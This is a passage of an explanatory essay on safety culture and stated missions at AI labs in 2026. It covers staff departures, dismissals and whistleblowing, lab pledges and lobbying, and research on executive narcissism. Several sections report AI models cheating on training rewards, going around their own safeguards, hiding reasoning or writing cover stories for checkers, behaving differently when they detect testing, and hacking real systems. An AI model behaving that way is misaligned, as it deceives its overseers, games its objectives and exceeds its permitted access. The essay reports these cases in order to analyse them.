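OpenAI also showed that there were limits. On 1 October it dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" that keeps its systems safe. All three were safety researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A few weeks earlier, two other OpenAI safety staff had written publicly that labs should slow down, and there are no reports that the company punished them.

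Employees therefore seem freer to give an alarming opinion than to reveal the evidence for it. Labs have legitimate reasons to restrict that evidence, since details of how a model escaped its controls could help an attacker. But the restriction makes it very hard for anyone to satisfy critics like Forlini, because researchers sound vague without the evidence and can lose their jobs for revealing it.

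David Robinson, who left OpenAI the same week, made specific objections without revealing secrets. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches in three and a half years there, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He published his reasons in The Atlantic, objecting to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

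Arithmetic supports his first point. If each launch had a 10% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure in 12 launches would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. A company can accept those odds if it can repair the damage afterwards. Robinson thought AI was becoming too powerful for that approach, and wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe.

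Aviation is an awkward example because it became safe partly through crash investigations, which are also a form of trial and error. But a plane crash kills a limited number of people, and others are left to investigate it. Robinson also blamed the company's culture. He wrote that the moment required a humility that doesn't come naturally to "people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

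OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely during training. It also said it held models back when it needed to slow down. TechCrunch did not report any connection between Robinson's departure and the three dismissals.

On 24 November, Axios reported, citing unnamed people, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

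Their first technical worry was that more capable models get better at cheating on the tests that labs reward them for passing during training, sometimes by going around their own safeguards. The second was that the most advanced models now sometimes hide the reasoning they write out before they answer, or write a cover story for whoever is checking, as Parekh explains in his account of the article. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading that reasoning. The two problems make each other worse, because a model that hides its cheating can earn the reward without anyone noticing.

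Axios had more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Even if all of them were employees, they would be about one in 400 of the staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, so "many" could mean a few dozen people or a few thousand. Some also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios article didn't include the executives' response to that charge.

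OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic is right, because a lab can still use a dangerous model it hasn't released to build the next one, which is what Coxon and Hubinger feared most, and outsiders would have even less chance to notice a problem.

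### How a company can act against its employees' wishes

Vojta Kovarik, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, has described how an AI company could gamble with the world even if every employee preferred that it didn't. He starts by noting that a company can't lose more than everything it has, so bankruptcy is as bad for its finances as the end of the world.

Suppose a lab can release a model now, with a 1% chance of killing everyone, or wait, with a 10% chance of going bankrupt. If the lab counts only money, releasing looks ten times safer. Almost any employee would choose to wait, since losing a job is much better than dying. Kovarik asks how the company might release the model anyway.

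High pay is the obvious way to get people to do something they would rather not do. A company can also hire selectively, choosing people who don't believe in the danger, or who believe in it but are too shy to speak up. A vague test of "culture fit" could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

Refusing alone is also hard. Suppose 100 researchers work on a training run, and 30 of them would refuse to start it if they knew at least 20 others would too. The company could replace five people in time but not 30, so the 30 would stop the run if they acted together. But a lone objector would lose her job and change nothing, so if each expects to be alone, each will keep working, and all 100 will seem willing to an outsider.

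OpenAI's staff managed to act together in 2023, when they threatened in a letter to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft, but their conditions were unusually favourable. They had jobs waiting, could see how many others had signed, and had a share sale to protect. People who refuse to train a dangerous model would probably not have jobs waiting elsewhere. A public resignation can still help, because worried employees can see from the replies how many colleagues agree with them.

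A company can also limit what people know. If only a small team understands how dangerous a model is, everyone else can work on it with a clear conscience. Kovarik jokes that the company could isolate that team and fire its members before they made friends. OpenAI does divide its internal discussions among workspaces with different permissions, but it would need to protect commercial secrets even if its models were harmless.

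Kovarik doesn't claim that these possible mechanisms are the main forces at real labs. Gao's replies to him give some evidence about OpenAI. Gao knew of only one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had arguably lost his job for acting on beliefs about existential risk. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for an alleged leak, and Gao called the circumstances complicated. He said most worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Gao presumably wrote this before the three dismissals of October 2026, since he didn't mention them.

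Gao's evidence counts against the idea that OpenAI routinely fired employees who worried about safety. It is more consistent with Kovarik's own remark that a company needn't fire people if it underfunds them until they leave. The superalignment team fits this description, since it reportedly never received the computing power it was promised and both its leaders left. But OpenAI was short of computing power for everything, so the team may have gone without because other teams needed it too.

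A simpler explanation for much of what happens at Anthropic may be that employees agree with the company. Someone who accepts the race argument thinks the lab's survival makes the world safer, so the company isn't going against her wishes when it pushes ahead. Coxon described his colleagues there this way. Kovarik's mechanisms matter more for people who reject the argument but keep working anyway, and nobody knows how many there are.

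### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people do when an organisation disappoints them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished between leaving ("exit") and complaining in the hope of improving things ("voice"). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which can give them time to complain but can also keep them quiet.

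Hirschman noticed that easy exit can weaken voice. When Nigeria's railways deteriorated, the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. The researchers most worried about safety could easily find other jobs, and each departure may have made it easier for the company to ignore those who stayed. But Leike's move to Anthropic also strengthened alignment research there, so safety research as a whole lost less than OpenAI did.

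A complaint carries more weight when the person making it might quit, which puts people who never leave at a disadvantage. The researchers Curi describes were influential because their employers were afraid of losing them. Unvested shares weaken the threat to quit, and few employees can make it often.

Exit also can't protect anyone from a danger that affects everybody. A customer can escape a bad railway by no longer using it, but Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry altogether, still has to live in the world his former colleagues are changing. Hirschman saw that this can trap conscientious people. The more harm their organisation might do, the more important it seems to stay and prevent the worst, so they may find it hardest to leave when they have the most reason to.

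This describes Hubinger's choice well, but it doesn't show that he chose wrongly. If he can make Anthropic's models safer, staying may do more good than another resignation. Yoshua Bengio disagrees and has urged safety researchers to leave.

Coxon and Robinson left their jobs and voiced their objections. They could speak more freely once they had left, and giving up a well-paid job made them easier to believe. However, an ex-employee's knowledge goes out of date within months. Hubinger can still see the newest models, but he has to decide what to say about them while Anthropic pays him.

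### How much did the objections change?

The labs changed several policies during 2026, but some of those decisions came too early to be credited to the employees who had asked for change. In the summer, before Coxon resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations after their models broke into real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In July, Amodei, Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, according to the Greek site Insider.gr, so they already supported having a way to slow down.

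For other decisions, employees had at least some part:

| What happened | Evidence that employees mattered | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group | Some researchers had openly criticised the group | A growing political backlash against AI |
| OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California | Employees say they pushed for the change | Safety incidents; a wish to shape rules that seemed inevitable |
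| Anthropic struggled to reach a deal with the Pentagon | Researchers complicated the talks, according to Curi | The company had already clashed with senior officials |

The donation is the best evidence that the researchers had influence. They had objected to that particular group, and a hacked website isn't by itself a reason to withhold money from it. But Brockman may also have noticed that voters were turning against AI companies. Employees and management give different accounts of the state bills. OpenAI told Curi that it welcomed internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depended on how quickly its own technology was advancing.

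Both stories could be true, because incidents and employees' objections can strengthen each other. Researchers often understand an incident before executives have decided how to describe it, and an incident makes executives more willing to listen to researchers who predicted it. Without the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's posts might have received about as much attention as Sharma's letter. The attack, in turn, might have looked like an ordinary security failure if nobody at the labs had spoken up.

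Lawmakers also responded, though Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned. After the November article, Representative Greg Casar, who supports the bill, said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. At a congressional hearing, lawmakers could ask employees for the specifics that Coxon's posts left out.

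## Are the stated missions sincere?

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon insisting that the fear inside the labs is "not a marketing stunt". People arguing about whether to believe him often conflate three claims: that the people who build AI really fear it, that they really want it to benefit humanity, and that their companies act on the fear or the wish. Each can be true without the others. Larry Page reportedly thinks AI could replace humans and doesn't mind. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says he has never worried about the technology. A chief executive could also fear human extinction and still run a company that makes it more likely.

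### Who gains from talk of doom

The crude version of the marketing hypothesis is that executives invented the danger. A stronger version, which doesn't require anyone to lie, is that people who warn of doom attract more money and attention than people who don't, whatever either group privately believes.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that several groups benefit from fear of AI. Companies that train large models can use it to press governments for rules that burden their competitors, including developers who release models openly. Entrepreneurs can use it to excite investors, who may reason that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be valuable. Frightening people is also easy publicity, and it lets a company or a politician claim to be the one who will save them. Businesses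 that help companies comply with regulations gain customers when governments introduce new rules.

Ng thought people could also talk themselves into alarm. A speaker gets praise for a mild warning and more for a stronger one, then feels obliged to stay consistent. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but also changes it, because someone who became afraid this way really is afraid. Ng admitted that any one person's motives are hard to guess and said he preferred to argue about policies. He also disclosed his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI.

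In October 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called this a convenient line for people who want to speed up AI, and judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Dario Amodei were sincere.

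The fullest recent case against Anthropic is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which compares the company's warnings with its business calendar. Clark co-wrote *When AI builds itself* three days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking the industry to slow down, and ten days later Anthropic released a new model. The second part of the essay came out 11 days after the shares began trading. *Same Song, New Ticker* admits that it can't prove the timing was deliberate.

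The coincidences are less striking for a company as busy as Anthropic. If a company has 12 launches or financial milestones a year at random times, an essay published on any given day has about a 54% chance of falling within 11 days of one of them (1 − (1 − 23/365)¹²). Coxon's resignation four days before the September essay was another obvious trigger for it. The publicity also wasn't plainly good for business. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that talk of killing all humans might complicate the listing.

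A sincere statement can also help sell a product. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) read Amodei's essay as a real prophecy that was also a marketing message, because a reputation for safety helps Anthropic win customers.

### Warnings from before there was a product

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied to the marketing hypothesis in late 2024, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* If talk of extinction served the technology industry, he reasoned, the heads of its biggest companies should talk about it most. But Elon Musk was then the only head of a big technology company who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg had said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos thought such fears were overhyped. Zuckerberg had also invited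 Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

This is a good answer to anyone who suspects an industry-wide conspiracy, but a weaker one to people who suspect only the AI labs. Microsoft has millions of customers to reassure, while a start-up that needs investors and recruits might gain from sounding dangerous.

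Lovely's better evidence is about timing. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when he had one of the world's most popular products to sell, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". Amodei's optimistic 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was partly a response to his reputation as a doomer. Both men sounded less alarmed as they had more to sell. In 2026 they raised the alarm again while preparing to take their companies public, but AI systems had also begun breaking into real companies that year, so the change could reflect either marketing or real concern.

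Altman's 2015 warning wasn't entirely disinterested, because three months later he was pitching an AI lab to Musk. Amodei's worries long predate his company. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*, which relays a New York Times report, he told a friend in 2007 that the singularity would arrive by 2040, and a high school classmate described him as "obsessed" with building AI correctly so that it wouldn't end the world. Amodei's later fame may have influenced the classmate's memory. Shane Legg put his concern in writing in a 2011 interview, calling AI his number one risk for the century. DeepMind was then a year old and had nothing to sell, though it needed investors.

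None of this shows that the fear is justified. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has "zero concerns" about extinction and calls Amodei "deluded", according to Fortune. That is a harsh criticism of Amodei's judgement, but it implies that he believes what he says.

### What they said in private

If the alarm were a performance, it should fade when the public isn't listening. In a 2022 internal memo, Amodei put the chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20 to 30%. Anthropic had no product on sale for most of that year. In September 2025 he gave a live audience almost the same figure, 25%, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. A year later he told CNN that he no longer liked such unconditional probabilities and that there was "some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high", according to NDTV Profit's *Can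 AI Kill Humans?* (2026)

Amodei may have changed only how he expresses the risk, though the later wording sounds like a retreat. He told CNN that careful development could keep the risk very low and that an unchecked race could make it high. Someone who put the risk at 10% with cooperation and 40% without it, and thought the two equally likely, would still put the overall risk at 25%. Amodei's public statements have been no more alarming than his private one. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, told readers to avoid "doomerism", which he defined as thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that the essay warned people not to take the danger too seriously or speak about it too plainly.

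Even in a staff memo, Anthropic's leader has a reason to sound at least as worried about AI as the staff are, because the company recruits people who worry about it. This is less of a problem with messages between colleagues. After Coxon resigned, one employee wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times.

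Amodei's private remarks about money are less idealistic. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, he defended seeking investment from the Gulf states and wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He had condemned Peter Thiel as immoral for giving $1.25 million to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, yet Thiel's venture fund joined a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026.

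### The documents in Musk v. OpenAI

People usually write diaries without expecting a jury to read them. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, according to Tom's Hardware, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also mentions entries from the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

The most revealing papers date from 2017, when OpenAI's founders had realised that donations wouldn't pay for the computing power they needed and were discussing a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, control of the board and the job of chief executive. Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that they had started OpenAI to avoid an AGI dictatorship. In the same email he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much, and whether AGI was his main motive. Sutskever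 was using the language of the public mission in private with colleagues, and he risked losing OpenAI's richest backer by doing so.

Brockman's diary from that autumn shows more mixed motives. He asked himself what would get him to $1 billion, and he liked the idea of making money from a for-profit company. He also wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him.

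Musk's side presented the diary as proof that Altman and Brockman had planned to enrich themselves while assuring him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that his lawyers had quoted sentences out of context, and that Brockman was thinking through an ultimatum from Musk, who wanted the company for himself. According to PBS, OpenAI's other co-founders said Musk had known of its plans all along. Musk's emails support part of OpenAI's account, because they show he was willing to have a for-profit company as long as he controlled it. The diary entries are good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, but not that money was his only motive.

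Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, asked the court to undo the organization's conversion to a for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

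The jury therefore never decided whether the founders' messages had created a "charitable trust", a legal duty to use Musk's money for the promised purpose, or whether Altman and Brockman had violated it. Fortune (2026) had identified these as the central questions. The finding that Musk sued too late fits OpenAI's claim that he had known for years what it was doing, but it doesn't show that the founders kept their promise.

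### What restraint has cost

Giving something up for a mission is usually better evidence of sincerity than a speech about it. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first Claude, and Amodei decided not to release it because he feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Nobody knew that at the time, because even OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to be a modest research preview, so the decision was easier than it would have been if Amodei had been certain of losing a fortune.

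The financial risk was clearer in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In early 2026 the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It risked a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon then declared it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. Whether or not a company should decide how the military uses AI, few would fight so large a customer over two clauses. The refusal also won Anthropic admirers, and Claude soon topped Apple's chart of free apps. Amodei was less dignified in private. Fortune reported that he apologised after someone leaked a memo in which he had called OpenAI's staff "gullible". The dispute shows that Anthropic would risk revenue for some of its principles, but those principles concerned surveillance and weapons rather than human extinction.

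OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Leaving so many chips idle for eleven days is expensive, which is some evidence that OpenAI's concern for safety is sincere. But it also had lawsuits and regulators to fear, because its agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

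80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives a less flattering example. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks because an Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

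### Pacing the frontier

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, labs in democratic countries would coordinate, and other countries, including China, would eventually join. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and gave evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China called it a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

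Other critics thought Amodei asked for too little. He conceded that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) argues that his remedy is feeble. Paddo noted that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Anthropic let METR spend 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, so it counts in Anthropic's favour that METR could publish it. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise concludes that the labs haven't given evaluators the full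 access they promised, because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he called this a substantial concession because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

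Outsiders can't check the delay directly because they never saw the original date and can't watch training begin. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's October prospectus, which disclosed a delay of more than a month and would have been legally dangerous to falsify. But the prospectus also shows that the November announcement wasn't entirely new, and that Anthropic had listed its safety measures among its business risks before presenting the delay to the public as leadership. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so nobody can say how much the essay contributed, but investors evidently didn't mind it.

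The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. The figure is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals don't have to wait. Anthropic can therefore make a large sacrifice that has very little effect on the world. The size of the sacrifice is evidence of how much its leaders care, but whether their caring helps depends on how much the sacrifice reduces the danger.

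### Promises that changed

The labs have also loosened a number of their commitments:

| Company | Earlier commitment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit that didn't need to make a financial return | A for-profit arm with capped returns in 2019; no cap from 2025 |
| OpenAI | A mission, in its tax filings, to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The filing for 2024 omits "safely" |
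| OpenAI | Fixed safeguards for high-risk models | Since April 2025 it may relax them if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | A pause in training if its safety measures fell behind | Since February 2026 it no longer promises to stop whatever its rivals do |
| Google | No AI for weapons or surveillance | It dropped the pledge in February 2025 |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. OpenAI's new mission statement repeats wording from its 2018 charter, so the missing "safely" may mean little. Its rule on relaxing safeguards in response to rivals requires it to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board, but the nonprofit's stake fell to about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's.

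Anthropic's change matters more because its pledge to stop had been the clearest sign that it differed from its competitors. Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. That may be true, but they were already racing when Anthropic made the promise, and people wanted such a promise so that it would hold even when keeping it hurt the company. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits, according to Fortune.

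The record on lobbying is no more consistent. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, but OpenAI had been urging European officials not to classify its general-purpose models as high-risk. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made some safety measures binding, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Their opposition weakens the case that they are concerned about safety, but it also weakens Ng's suggestion that large labs want heavy rules to burden competitors.

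Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, in 2025. But critics said the draft federal bill it circulated in 2026 would override parts of that law, according to Tech Trenches. Under the draft, a model could be halted only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei wrote that federal law should set minimum standards and that states should be free to exceed them in most areas. He may have listened to his critics, and Anthropic's next draft will show whether the company meant the change.

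### Afraid, and in a hurry

Good intentions are harder to document than fear, because almost every company professes them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei offered some evidence, including Anthropic's early research into what happens inside models, which he said had no commercial value at the time. The founders' pledge to give away most of their shares would be stronger evidence if they keep it. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), based on more than two dozen interviews, traces his sense of responsibility to his parents, but reports that others think he wants to shape AI to his liking and shut out competitors. These accounts could both be true, because someone who wants to help everyone and trusts nobody else to do it will try to stay in control.

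A company can also keep stating its mission after its conduct has changed. According to The Week, Parmy Olson pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg kept talking about "connecting people" after Facebook went public in 2012, while the company found new ways to keep users scrolling. He may well have been sincere even as the company did this.

Sincere fear may even make a company more dangerous. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take fewer precautions the more they fear a rival's success. An executive who believes that the wrong winner could end the world has a much stronger reason to skip precautions and get there first than one who talks of doom only to sell software and would see a rival's victory as lost revenue.

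## Do the missions reflect grandiosity or responsibility?

Someone who sincerely wants to save the world can still be grandiose. They may be wrong about how powerful AI is, whether they are the right person to handle it, or whether they have any right to risk other people's lives.

People are grandiose about the technology if they expect more of AI than it can do, and we can check that by comparing what they predicted, and by when, with what happened. They are grandiose about themselves if they think the outcome depends on them much more than it does. We can get some evidence of that from what happens when somebody leaves or refuses to take part. They are grandiose about their right to decide if they make choices for people who never gave permission. We can examine this by asking whether anyone outside the company can say no, though no forecast can test it.

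Responsibility can mean foresight, such as noticing a danger early and warning others. It can also mean acting carefully, such as testing a model before releasing it. Or it can mean answering to the people you affect, who can demand reasons, compensation or a halt. A lab could foresee the danger and work carefully without answering to anyone.

### Were the claims about AI inflated?

Sam Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that people had thought OpenAI's founders were insane when they announced in 2015 that they would work on AGI. Many experts did dismiss the idea, so this is more than the usual story successful founders like to tell about how everyone laughed at them.

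Some of the ambitions now look much less foolish. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). The problem concerns the equations that describe moving fluids, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution since 2000. A week earlier, Anthropic had used Claude to turn an important proof into a form that a computer can check, which took 11 days instead of the years people had expected.

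These results are hard to reconcile with some of the criticism from a year earlier. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the industry's concentration of power, called AGI a mythology that hides how shallow existing models are. It cited scholars who argue that AI can't create anything, only remix what people have made. A model that solves a problem no human had solved is doing more than remixing, at least in mathematics.

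The institute also cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Those researchers could still be right, because the labs have changed their training methods as well as building bigger models, and because nobody agrees on what would count as AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. That definition depends on profit rather than ability, so a system that doesn't resemble a mind could meet it and a superhuman AI mathematician could fail to.

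Predictions with dates are easier to check:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: within ten years a computer will be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, and another beat the world chess champion in 1997 |
| I. J. Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not before 2000 | Wrong |
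| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: within five years AI will read scans better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train and need them |
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI will be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025 | Too early; models were better than experts at some tasks and worse at many others |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Claude wrote 90% of Anthropic's own code in September 2026 |
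| Shane Legg, 2011: an even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Still open |

These are famous examples rather than a fair sample, but they show a common pattern. People in AI are often right about what machines will eventually do but wrong about when. The timing matters, because hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice would now be short of radiologists. And anyone who predicts AGI within two years, every year, will seem prescient if it ever arrives. Supporters of the Reagan administration's AI programme could also have said they were merely early. The AI Now Institute recalls that the administration spent $1 billion in the 1980s on general advances in AI, and that the programme failed.

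The largest claims, about what AI will do to the world, have the least evidence behind them. Demis Hassabis's plan to solve everything with AI has worked for at least one large problem, predicting the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei has written that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but that remains a forecast. We can't infer from solving an equation how quickly a new drug can get through clinical trials, or how likely AI is to kill everyone.

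*On the Psychology of AI People* (Romero, 2025) gives three possible explanations for the builders' strange statements: they might be lying, they might be correct because they see things outsiders can't, or they might be honest and mistaken. Romero says these possibilities exclude each other, which is true of any single statement. But the builders make many claims, and the same person can be correct about what AI will be able to do, mistaken about when, and dishonest in a sales pitch.

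### What research on narcissistic executives found

Psychologists use "narcissism" more precisely than most people do. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (2024), a study of chief executives and their management teams, quotes an older definition that includes "a grandiose yet fragile sense of self," entitlement, a preoccupation with success and demands for admiration.

Chief executives rarely agree to take personality tests, so Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick looked for signs of narcissism that anyone could observe. In *It's all about me* (2007), they studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They combined five measures into an index: how prominent the executive's photograph was in the annual report, how often press releases named the executive, how often the executive used words such as "I" and "me" in interviews, and the executive's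 cash pay and non-cash pay, each relative to the second-highest earner's.

Companies whose leaders scored high on the index changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme results. *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007) quotes Chatterjee and Hambrick as writing that such leaders "gravitate to bold and highly visible choices". On average, though, their companies did no better or worse than others.

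That average is less reassuring for AI than for ordinary business. An investor who owns shares in 100 computer companies can ignore big wins and losses that cancel out, but if one of the losses could be human extinction, no win would make up for it.

Extreme results also affect who leads an industry. Imagine 500 bold founders and 500 cautious ones whose companies do equally well on average. If 4% of the bold founders and 1% of the cautious ones build a giant company, 20 of the 25 giants will have bold founders. Bold people could therefore lead most of the frontier labs even if boldness didn't help the typical founder, and their success wouldn't show that their gambles had been wise.

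The index has serious limits. Public relations staff choose photographs, boards set pay, and a correlation can't show that narcissism caused the acquisitions. The measure based on pronouns looks especially doubtful. Carey, Brucks and colleagues tested 4,811 people in English and German, using five measures of narcissism (*Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns revisited*). After correcting an error, they reported a correlation of 0.01 between narcissism and saying "I", which accounts for about a hundredth of one per cent of the variation. The other indicators may still work, and an interview with a chief executive isn't an ordinary conversation, but counting "I" in Altman's or Amodei's speeches would tell us almost nothing about whether they are narcissistic.

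The pay measures would also give odd results at AI labs. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned enough to pay for health insurance, so he would have looked unusually modest. Amodei would look modest too, because Anthropic's seven founders have roughly equal stakes. We can't infer from this whether either man thinks he should steer history.

A later study used the same approach on 300 large American companies. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, reports that narcissistic chief executives were more likely to copy strategies from companies where they had worked before, and less likely to be influenced by what their fellow directors had seen at other companies. If the same is true at AI labs, experienced outsiders on the board may restrain a narcissistic leader less than people hope.

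An executive can be overconfident without craving admiration. The psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three forms of overconfidence in 2008: overestimating your own performance, wrongly thinking you are better than other people, and being too sure your beliefs are accurate. Whatever their founders' personalities, the labs that each consider themselves the most careful show the second form as a group, because at most one of them can be right.

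### Why nobody should diagnose executives from a distance

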